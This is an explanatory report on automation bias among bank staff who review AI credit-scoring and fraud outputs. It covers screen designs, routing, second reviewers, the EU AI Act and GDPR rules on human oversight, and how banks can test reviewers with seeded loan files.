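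In theory, reviewers who trust an AI too much will readily follow a simple message, so a bank could steer them to the right decision if it knew each reviewer's own impression of each applicant and could move the line to suit. With a single line for everyone, these reviewers have even less reason to pause over a marginal case, because the screen no longer shows that it is marginal.

The benefit may also depend on the people and the task. As Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge, Agarwal and colleagues tested coarse AI assessments on online fact-checkers and found no advantage over exact ones. This may be partly because the fact-checkers could search the web for their own evidence.

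Individuals also differed widely. Compared with no AI, the 50% threshold raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well unaided. Less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a threshold for each person from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a further experiment that adapts the AI's signals to individual underwriters.

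### Making reviewers think before they see the output

Cognitive forcing aims to reduce over-reliance by making it harder to accept an output without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs, in which people had to record their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its suggestion, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefits were larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

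Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the first version with loan specialists. In about 90% of cases, chosen at random, specialists estimated the chance of repayment after seeing the first piece of information, usually the application, and again after seeing the second. In the rest, they gave only a final estimate. Recording an early estimate had no systematic effect on their decisions or final estimates. Neither did seeing the AI's output before the application.

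This suggests that writing down a number is not enough to change how professionals use a score. It is a weaker test of whether forcing reduces over-reliance, because these specialists already trusted their own judgement too much. Slowing down acceptance can do little for people who rarely accept a score too readily, and it might even make them hold more firmly to a poor first guess.

The car-price experiment shows that people can over-rely on AI even after recording their own judgement. Every participant first classified each car alone, yet they still gave up about one right answer each. Matschak and colleagues propose also asking people to justify any change they make to match the AI, but they didn't test this. Banks usually do the reverse and ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the software.

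Delaying the output has a more obvious drawback, which is the added time. If reviewers spend 43 seconds on a file, as the loan specialists did, a 30-second wait would add about 70% unless they read the file while they wait. An adviser with 400 applications a month would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes of that month waiting. The delay may be reasonable for a mortgage, but in a branch with a queue it could encourage advisers to open the next file and come back only for the answer.

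Showing the output only on request raises a different problem, because the people who need it may not ask. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose their screen, 35 of the 149 wanted no AI, 45 wanted an above-or-below message and 69 wanted the exact probability. Among those who had earned most with the exact probability, 13% chose no AI. Specialists who turned down the AI were older on average and more likely to have never used AI. Output on request would suit reviewers who rely too much on the software, but would let those who already underuse it ignore it altogether.

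Users don't always resist changes to a screen. The specialists who chose the above-or-below message would have given up 3.8 of the 10 cents they earned per correct answer to have it. They seem to have liked having less to interpret, whereas cognitive forcing gives people more to do.

### Sending only some cases to people

A bank can also reduce the number of outputs each reviewer sees, as the German lenders do by sending only yellow lights to a risk analyst. Results from the study by Agarwal and colleagues support this approach, since fact-checkers beat the AI when it was unsure but did worse than the AI when it was confident.

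Routing by uncertainty concentrates analysts' effort where errors are most common, but it leaves the other cases without human review. Suppose software processes 1,000 applications and marks 200 as uncertain. It gets 70% of those right, which leaves 60 errors, and 97% of the other 800 right, which leaves 24. If analysts see only the uncertain cases, they can find 60 of the 84 errors in a fifth of the files, and can spend five times as long on each file in the same total time. The other 24 errors, like the red light in the severance case, reach no analyst.

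Lu and Zhang recommend almost the opposite division of work, with the machine handling borderline cases and people looking for its mistakes when an applicant's features form no consistent pattern. An algorithm may be better than a person at weighing many small differences near the threshold, while a person may do better with an unusual combination that the algorithm has misread. Their participants were microloan evaluators with full files, so their result may be more relevant to lending than one from fact-checkers, but the two groups also differed in their tasks and the AI they used.

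Two theoretical models give further reasons to doubt that one rule suits every bank. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which staff suffer an extra penalty for mistakes made against the AI's advice. In that model, giving no recommendation when the AI is unsure can help, because staff then feel free to use their own judgement. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who can pay for a closer review of a case and shares the losses from wrong decisions with the software's provider. Because starting a review is costly, the best advice focuses on whether the case deserves one. It can give the same message for some applicants who would narrowly pass and some who would narrowly fail.

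A bank may route applicants by risk instead of uncertainty. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the American bank Wells Fargo, in a class action alleging discrimination, has defended its Enhanced Credit Score as an internal tool that assigns higher-risk applicants to more experienced specialists. Under this system, an applicant whom the software wrongly rates as safe will go to a less experienced specialist, who may be less likely to notice the error.

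The evidence on routing is limited to models and inferences from experiments in which people reviewed both clear and unclear cases. A direct test would have the same staff review every case in some weeks and only the routed cases in other weeks, then count the errors that got through in each.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer seems an obvious safeguard, but the result depends on what happens when the two disagree. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 900 of 1,000 applications right, and a skilled reviewer who corrects 60 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 30 of its 900 correct outputs. Add an equally skilled colleague whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's:

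| Rule | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 30 | 930 |
| Override if either objects | 84 | 59 | 925 |
| Override only if both object | 36 | 1 | 935 |

When either of two reviewers can override the AI, they follow 16% of its wrong outputs, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. But they make fewer right decisions than a single reviewer because they also reject so many correct outputs. Requiring both to object produces the most right decisions, although the reviewers then follow 64% of the wrong outputs. It also takes less work, since the second reviewer sees only the 90 files that the first wants to override. A bank that mainly fears missed errors, as in money-laundering control, would still prefer to let either reviewer override.

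Two people who see the same red light and read the same documents won't make independent mistakes. If they always make the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. Hiding the software's output and the first decision from the second reviewer would help, though the same forged payslip could still fool both. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there to catch mistakes.

Dreyfuss and Hoong point to medical research in which second opinions improved judgements, including cancer diagnoses. None of the lending experiments discussed here tested a second human reviewer, so the size of any benefit in a bank is unknown.

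### Accountability for the process or the result

A bank can hold reviewers accountable for how they reached a decision or for how the loan turned out. In the car-price experiment, participants who held the AI more responsible for the outcome abandoned more of their correct answers. Matschak and colleagues also cite a review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, which found that people think more carefully when they expect to answer for their judgements. Both findings suggest that reviewers who feel responsible will check more, although the first is only a correlation.

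Accountability for results has had mixed effects in lending. When the Chinese lender began to evaluate officers on default rates as well as approvals, the policy made soft information more valuable but algorithm aversion more harmful. Chen and colleagues found that mental fatigue also became more harmful, perhaps because officers who felt more responsible made larger changes even when tired. The officers had never deferred much to the AI, so the policy's effect on staff who do is unknown.

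Performance pay can also change what reviewers want to know. When Chan tied participants' bonuses to loan repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since an explanation might have revealed discrimination that participants would have felt obliged to correct at their own expense. They avoided explanations less when the screen presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have added to what they knew and improved their decisions. A bank that wants its staff to read explanations may therefore have to display them by default.

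Under process accountability, a lender would judge reviewers on whether they examined the relevant documents and gave reasons that fit the evidence. Reviewers who made a sound decision would not be blamed if the borrower defaulted, so they would have one less reason to follow a red light just to protect themselves. The danger is that staff learn to produce the right paperwork without reviewing the case carefully. The Chinese lender required notes from every officer, so its data can't show what the requirement achieved, and the case for process accountability rests mostly on the reasoning above.

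### Comparison with training

The effects of screen changes and training are hard to compare because researchers measured different things. Vicente and Matute's warning reduced the share of wrong outputs that people followed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 3 in another. Dreyfuss and Hoong measured accuracy on all files, whether the output was right or wrong.

The AI in the loan experiment was wrong about 18% of the time. As a rough estimate, a warning that reduced how often people followed wrong outputs by 13 percentage points, and had no other effect, would raise accuracy with that AI by about 2.3 points, compared with the 4 points from coarsening. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the same warning would add less than one point. But the warning discourages people from following bad advice, while coarsening mostly led specialists to accept good advice, so a bank needs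 to know which mistake its staff make before it chooses.

Explanations and warnings are easier to compare, because both experiments counted how often people accepted wrong outputs. In the FCA's experiment, adding the decision rule to an otherwise identical explanation made participants 12 percentage points more likely to accept a decision that relied too heavily on one factor. This increase was almost as large as the reduction from the warning in its more successful trial. A poorly designed screen could therefore undo much of what a course achieves, although the two experiments involved different people and tasks.

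The evidence so far shows one clear advantage of training, a reduction in omission errors. Students who had practised with faults the system had missed were far less likely to overlook the next one. The experiments on explanations, coarsening and cognitive forcing all tested outputs that people could see. When fraud software fails to flag a forged payslip, there is no score to simplify or explanation to read. A screen could still require the adviser to add up the monthly figures and enter the total before the result appears, but this idea still needs testing.

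## What do regulators require of human reviewers and their training?

EU law has the most explicit rules on reviewers. The AI Act refers to automation bias by name, and from December 2027 it will require banks to give the people who oversee AI credit scoring the training and authority they need. Models already in use by then may be exempt. Every bank in the EU that uses AI already has a weaker duty to support its staff's AI literacy. Elsewhere, banking supervisors have addressed reviewers mostly in guidance or speeches.

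### Three duties in the AI Act

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it to use, under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and a bank that builds one for itself is both.

The strictest oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals but not companies. AI that detects financial fraud is exempt, so these rules would not apply to the software behind an analyst's fraud alerts.

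Article 14 of the EU AI Act (reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, and "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and found little in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. Because the wording refers to relying on an output, it may not cover omission errors.

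The bank's own duty under Article 26(2) is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. One account of German lending suggests that front-desk advisers may not depart from a clear red light. If so, they lack the authority to oversee those decisions, however well the bank trains them.

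The German software might fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, which probably excludes software that follows if-then rules written by a bank's managers. The bank would then have none of these duties, even if its advisers readily deferred to the traffic light.

Article 4 is broader because it covers staff who work with any AI system. It originally required firms to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The new version adds that firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by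 the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both versions.

The Omnibus changed the three duties as follows:

| Duty | Who must act | When it applies to credit scoring | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Already applies | Weaker wording |
| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Providers | From 2 December 2027 | Start date only |
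| Assign competent, trained overseers with authority (Article 26) | Deployers | From 2 December 2027 | Start date only |

EU lawmakers said they weakened Article 4 because a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and placed an extra burden on smaller ones. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. None of the three duties sets a number of training hours or a test that staff must pass. A bank could probably satisfy Article 4 with a general course on AI, although such courses have not consistently reduced over-reliance.

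### Which scoring models the new duties will reach

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for lenders by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a private bank puts a scoring model into service before the new date, the duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore use the same model for years without having to meet Article 26(2). Lenders often retrain their models on newer loans, and it is unclear when retraining would count as a significant change in design.

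Laux and Ruschemeier point to another possible gap. Providers may decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. The staff who make that assessment might still defer to the system, but the duty to make them aware of automation bias would not apply. This gap should matter less for consumer credit, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act, and scoring an individual's creditworthiness normally involves profiling.

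### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how far a lender can leave decisions to software by giving people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, this right applies only when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

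Having an employee make the final decision may not be enough for a bank to avoid Article 22. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, shows why. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving information from Schufa, the German credit bureau. OQ asked Schufa for details of the data behind the credit score, and the dispute reached a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU, the EU's highest court, whether producing a score could count as an automated decision.

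The CJEU ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The judgment relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of lending. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that court said a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

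Under the judgment, the credit bureau may be making an automated decision if a bank's staff nearly always reject people with low scores, even though a bank employee signs the rejection. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even where that employee has real power to decide otherwise.

However, the test measures how much a score influences outcomes, which is different from automation bias. Suppose a bank rejects 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have read every file and found good reasons to approve only 30, or they may have opened only a few files. The score appears to influence outcomes equally in both cases, but only the second suggests complacency. The CJEU set no percentage above which a lender draws strongly on a score.

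Some German lenders combine a Schufa score with their own rating to produce a traffic light for advisers. If the Schufa score has little weight in the result, the bank may not be drawing strongly on it, even if advisers always follow the light. But if advisers follow the light without any real review, the bank itself may be making an automated decision.

Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person gives explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption covered Schufa's scoring. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A reviewer then has to reconsider an output that has already led to a rejection, and may defer to it.

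Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could comply with the AI Act, training its overseers and making them aware of automation bias, and still have a process that counts as automated under the GDPR. The Act governs how providers and deployers set up oversight, whereas the CJEU looked at how much the score influenced the loan decision.

### What financial supervisors have said

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks operating in the EU, has called for human checks throughout automated processes. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, the EBA's head of digital finance said that people should check AI credit assessments at several points, and a colleague said banks should keep at least a minimum of human oversight in identity checks and fraud detection. These interview statements create no new duty.

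Under UK data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a binding rule that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and firms must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026, on AI in retail financial services, does not bind firms but may influence later policy.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk management guidelines that include human oversight among the controls it expects of financial firms. Its guidelines describe good practice and are not legally binding.

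The Reserve Bank of India's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told banks in an August 2026 speech, rather than in a regulation, to build in "meaningful human oversight", including the ability to override a model. ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026) reports that he also held banks responsible for their decisions, whatever the model or its vendor had done.

US banking agencies have traditionally addressed the issue through guidance on model risk. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance calling for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. It was mainly for people who develop, test and govern models, and included little for a loan officer reviewing a single application.

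These positions all favour human involvement, but they leave banks to work out what makes it effective.

### Can a duty of awareness cure the bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it. The provider controls some of the causes, such as a confusing screen, while the bank controls others, such as workload and accountability. Yet Article 14 places the explicit duty of awareness only on the provider, which can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce the workload at a branch.

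Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the EU AI Act's duty on automation bias as a requirement only to warn users. Warnings have had mixed results in experiments, which suggests that this would be a poor safeguard. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that providers should take measures that reduce the bias rather than only warn about it. They also read Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to address the causes of the bias that are within their control.

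Even on this reading, a breach would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely shows what caused it. An adviser who accepts a forged payslip may have trusted the software too much, or may not know how to recognise a forgery. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what staff were told and use time stamps to see how long they spent on each case. Time stamps would be most useful if an adviser had approved hundreds of complex files within seconds.

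Experts would also need to know which outputs were wrong, and nobody can determine that for rejected loan applicants. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, even the standard is in dispute. A provider says that women should be selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still consider the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold.

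A duty that focuses on over-reliance could also lead reviewers to trust AI outputs too little. To show compliance, a provider might design a system that encourages people to doubt its outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer and the people affected would be harmed if reviewers rejected good outputs as a result. This is a serious concern in lending, where several studies found that professionals already made too little use of good algorithms.

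Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion. This would let the requirements change as evidence improves. They acknowledge that the research is unsettled and that lawmakers may be unwilling to require firms to test every oversight arrangement.

### Does requiring a human reviewer do more harm than good?

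Some critics object to mandatory human oversight itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use, and let the agency and its supplier shift responsibility to the employee who failed to catch a mistake. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their oversight works, and submit both to public review.

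Johannes Walter, who worked on the credence-good experiment, makes a similar point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and assume they can stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

Defenders give three main reasons for keeping a person involved. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, drew these from a review of the literature:

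- **Correcting errors.** A person may notice a mistake or a discriminatory result.
- **Accountability.** An AI system has no legal personality and can't compensate anyone, whereas the law can hold a person responsible.
- **Empathy.** A person can take account of circumstances that a fixed standard ignores, as a teacher might on learning that a struggling student cares for siblings at home.

These arguments mainly concern what oversight should achieve. Corrêa and colleagues accept that reviewers may over-rely on a system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They conclude that the Act only partly supports the three aims, in part because it provides too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight.

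Both sides have evidence on whether reviewers correct errors. Critics can cite the doctors who followed wrong advice, and the European bankers and HR staff who did not filter out discrimination even after researchers had told them about it. Defenders can cite the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who noticed many scores that were too low, and the microloan evaluators who improved on an accurate algorithm. The severance case shows what a reviewer could contribute to a lending decision. Green's claim is therefore too broad for credit decisions, but the defenders' claim holds only for reviewers who can tell which outputs to override.

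An experiment in finance gives some support to the argument that a reviewer can legitimise a flawed system. At the German savings bank, customers were more willing to follow the AI's investment advice when a banker had worked with the AI, although the banker had not made the advice more accurate. This suggests that customers could also trust a faulty system more if they knew a person was involved, though the experiment did not test one.

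The German interviews suggest that personal accountability can encourage deference, but nobody has measured whether oversight rules lead banks to blame reviewers for the software's faults.

A bank can also be legally responsible without a reviewer, because the bank is a legal person even though its software is not. Malhotra's speech applied this principle to Indian banks. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to hold banks responsible than to have an employee review every output. A reviewer adds useful accountability only if they could have prevented the mistake. Blaming an adviser who has seconds per file and no power to override the output would do little to prevent the next mistake, and Article 26(2) would require the bank to choose an overseer with more authority and support.

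## How can a bank test whether its reviewers and its training work?

A bank can test whether its reviewers catch wrong outputs by giving them files with known errors, first in a trial and then, with safeguards, in their everyday work. Attendance records aren't enough, because they only show who took a course.

While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed making such tests compulsory for every high-risk use of AI. The simplest version compares the results of human oversight with what would have happened without it. Of the three reviewers described earlier, the skilled one would pass and the one who overrode at random would fail. Walter wanted the Act to limit or prohibit human oversight where it failed to prevent harm or added to it. The duties lawmakers adopted include no such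 test.

If a bank's reviewers fail the test, removing them could make its loan decisions solely automated, which the GDPR restricts. It may be more practical to give the reviewers more time or a better screen and test them again.

A checklist is cheaper than an experiment, but an auditor could confirm that staff have heard about automation bias and had training even if they catch no errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, recognise this weakness but also warn that experiments are expensive, need specialist skills and may produce results that don't apply elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a firm should repeat experiments after every software update or change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Experiments should suit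 large lenders better than most firms, because many of their staff do the same task with the same software.

### A trial with past loans

The bank starts with old loans whose outcomes it knows. Because an outcome alone doesn't establish the right decision, two experienced credit officers should judge each file without seeing the software's output, and the bank should keep only files where their judgement matches the outcome. It then gives some of these files a wrong output:

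- **Bad input data.** The software rejects a borrower because someone typed a monthly income of €1,900 instead of €2,900. The payslips show the correct figure.
- **A missing fact.** The software rejects a self-employed borrower because the form had no room for a signed two-year contract, which is in the file.
- **Faulty logic.** The software approves a borrower after counting a one-off bonus as regular pay. A letter from the employer says the bonus won't recur.

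The trial needs all three because some errors are much easier to spot than others, as the FCA's experiment showed. Some test errors should also differ from those in the course, because the spacecraft trainees improved only on the type of failure they had practised.

A bank could have each reviewer judge 40 files, 10 with wrong AI outputs and 30 with correct ones. Reviewers should have the same screen, time limits, authority and pay incentives as in their normal work. In an experiment reported in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013), commercial bank loan officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than under pay-for-performance. A test that pays for accuracy could therefore give a misleading picture of a branch that rewards lending volume.

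The bank then randomly assigns half the reviewers to train now and half to train later. Both groups take the test soon after the first group's training, and again about six months later with new files. The second group trains only after the second test, so the bank can see whether any advantage from the training lasts. The training experiments described earlier did not measure this.

The main results are the share of wrong outputs reviewers override, the share of correct outputs they reject, and the time they spend on each file. Reviewers should also write down why they overrode an output, so that someone who doesn't know which group a reviewer is in can check whether that reviewer found the error or made a lucky guess.

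### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose untrained reviewers catch 40% of wrong outputs, and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the trial's power). If all judgements were independent, the number of judgements on wrong outputs needed in each group would be

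n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

Ten judgements by one person are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to catch most errors and a careless one few. Researchers who randomise whole classes have the same problem with students in a class. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

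design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of seeded files per reviewer, and ICC is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer. With 10 files and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs 170 × 2.8 = 476 judgements, or 48 reviewers. Other assumptions give these numbers of reviewers per group:

| Seeded files per reviewer | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
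|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 48 | 62 |
| 10 | 21 | 33 | 48 |
| 20 | 12 | 25 | 41 |

At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the files from 10 to 20 reduces the number of reviewers needed per group by only seven, and no number of files would reduce it below 34. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.2, but that range comes from groups of people. One person's judgements could be more alike, so the correlation for reviewers could be above 0.2. A pilot would give the bank a rough figure of its own.

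If a fifth of the reviewers may leave before the second test, the bank should start with 60 in each group. To stop trained staff from passing on what they learned to untrained colleagues, the bank might assign whole branches to train now or later, but it would then need even more reviewers. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends adding clusters (here, branches) or checking the statistical power by simulation when a trial is small.

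A small bank may not have 96 reviewers. With 20 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise from 40% to about 63% or more. Testing everyone before the training as well would help, because the bank could then account for each reviewer's starting skill.

The trial is much less able to detect harm. With 48 reviewers judging 30 correct outputs each and the same correlation of 0.2, it could reliably detect a rise in wrong rejections from 5% to about 13%, but not a smaller one. If the software is right 95% of the time, a rise of less than one percentage point would cancel the benefit of catching 55% of errors instead of 40%. The bank should therefore report the range of harm that its results can't rule out, because a finding of "no significant increase" in wrong rejections could miss a rise large enough to cancel the benefit.

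### What airports learned from test images

Airports have long tested security staff during live work. A system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who suspect a threat press a button and learn at once whether it was a test. The aim is to measure their performance and give them practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few test images must retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening.

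*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether scores on test images reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It covers about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more test images were also more likely to catch the real items. But scores were higher on test images than in covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of test images may catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

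One reason may be that many test images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had used a bag. Seeded loan files could have similar giveaways, such as a customer with no earlier correspondence, and reviewers might learn to recognise the test instead of the error.

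Scores also depend on luck, because some test images are easier than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. A reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication, took roughly 100 images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and that took 214 images on average. If 2% of the 400 applications an adviser handles each month were seeded files, the adviser would need about a year to complete 100 of them. A 20-person team would produce 160 results a month, so a bank could follow the team's average much sooner.

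These figures imply that two results from the same screener correlate at only about 0.02. If loan reviewers differed from one another as little as the screeners did, the trial would need 21 people per group instead of 48. But scores from ten files would then have a reliability of only about 0.2, so they would barely distinguish one reviewer from another. If the correlation were 0.2, the trial would need more people, but individual scores from ten files would have a reliability of 0.7.

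Banks also need to replace their test files regularly. Over the four years, screeners' scores rose until the scores differed too little to separate good performers from average ones. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or just more familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell which, and recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

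### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A trial in which a quarter of outputs are wrong probably overstates how many errors reviewers catch at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these cases added, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in this session.

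The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and the radiologists also knew that the later session was a study. Still, the bank should use the trial mainly to compare trained and untrained reviewers, and use seeded files in live work to estimate how many errors get through.

Seeding may also make reviewers more alert. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners found more banned items when the items were common, and kept finding more after they became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study tested several remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. But these bursts also increased false alarms.

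In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) found that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening changed how readily people reported a tumour. They found no convincing evidence that people became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue than under the usual two-reader system. Seeded errors alone might therefore make loan reviewers more suspicious of all outputs, including correct ones. Live tests should include ordinary files with known correct outputs so that the bank can measure this.

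### Keeping test files away from real customers

It is safer for a bank to add a complete test file to the queue under an invented name than to copy the airports and put a wrong output on a real application, because a real customer might lose a loan if the reviewer accepted that output. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and blocked the results from official use. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the researchers revealed that the case was a test.

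Each test file would need a hidden marker that the bank's other systems can read. The marker should stop the file from triggering a payment, a letter, a credit bureau enquiry or a report to the authorities. It should also keep the result out of the data used to retrain the software. Someone outside the reviewing team should hold a list of all test files and check each day that none has gone past the review stage. Reviewers may phone an applicant's employer, so the file needs a phone number that a member of the test team answers.

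If a bank alters the output on a real application, the software must intercept the decision, reveal the test and make the reviewer decide again with the true output. Similarly, an airport screener who finds a test image must examine the bag again without it.

*Human review*, from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists giving reviewers deliberately misleading information ("mystery shopping") as an optional way to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rates.

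### When reviewers know about the tests

Everyone in a trial knows they are being tested, so both groups may check more carefully than usual. The difference between the groups could still mislead the bank if the course taught people what examiners look for instead of how to review a file.

A bank can tell reviewers that their live work includes test files, as long as they can't tell which files are tests. The radiologists had agreed to take part in the study, yet none reported recognising an inserted case. Airport screeners also knew about the test images, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. If knowing about the tests makes staff more careful with every file, the bank benefits, but its results won't show how staff would behave if the tests stopped.

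Immediate feedback can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no test image. Similarly, a bank adviser who queries an output and learns that the file is not a test might conclude that the output is right. The feedback should include a reminder that the query still needs an answer.

Penalties would make test scores harder to interpret. If reviewers lose a bonus for each seeded error they miss, they can protect themselves by overriding more outputs, including correct ones. A score from ten files is also too imprecise to base a penalty on. A reviewer who catches four of ten seeded errors could plausibly have a true detection rate of between 17% and 69%.

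### What routine records can add

A bank can start with its own records, which show how often each reviewer overrides the software. That rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right, and reviewers with unusual applicants may have good reason to override more often. A sudden change is more informative. If a whole team's overrides halve after a software update, either the software has improved or the team has stopped checking, and a batch of files with planted errors could show which. The ICO expects organisations to log the reasons for overrides as well, which can reveal a repeated fault if, for example, ten advisers all correct the same income field.

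A log can also record a human decision when the person only approved the software's output. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment, describes a manager who rubber-stamped the rejection of candidates that the software had marked red. The regulator treated those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had approved them.

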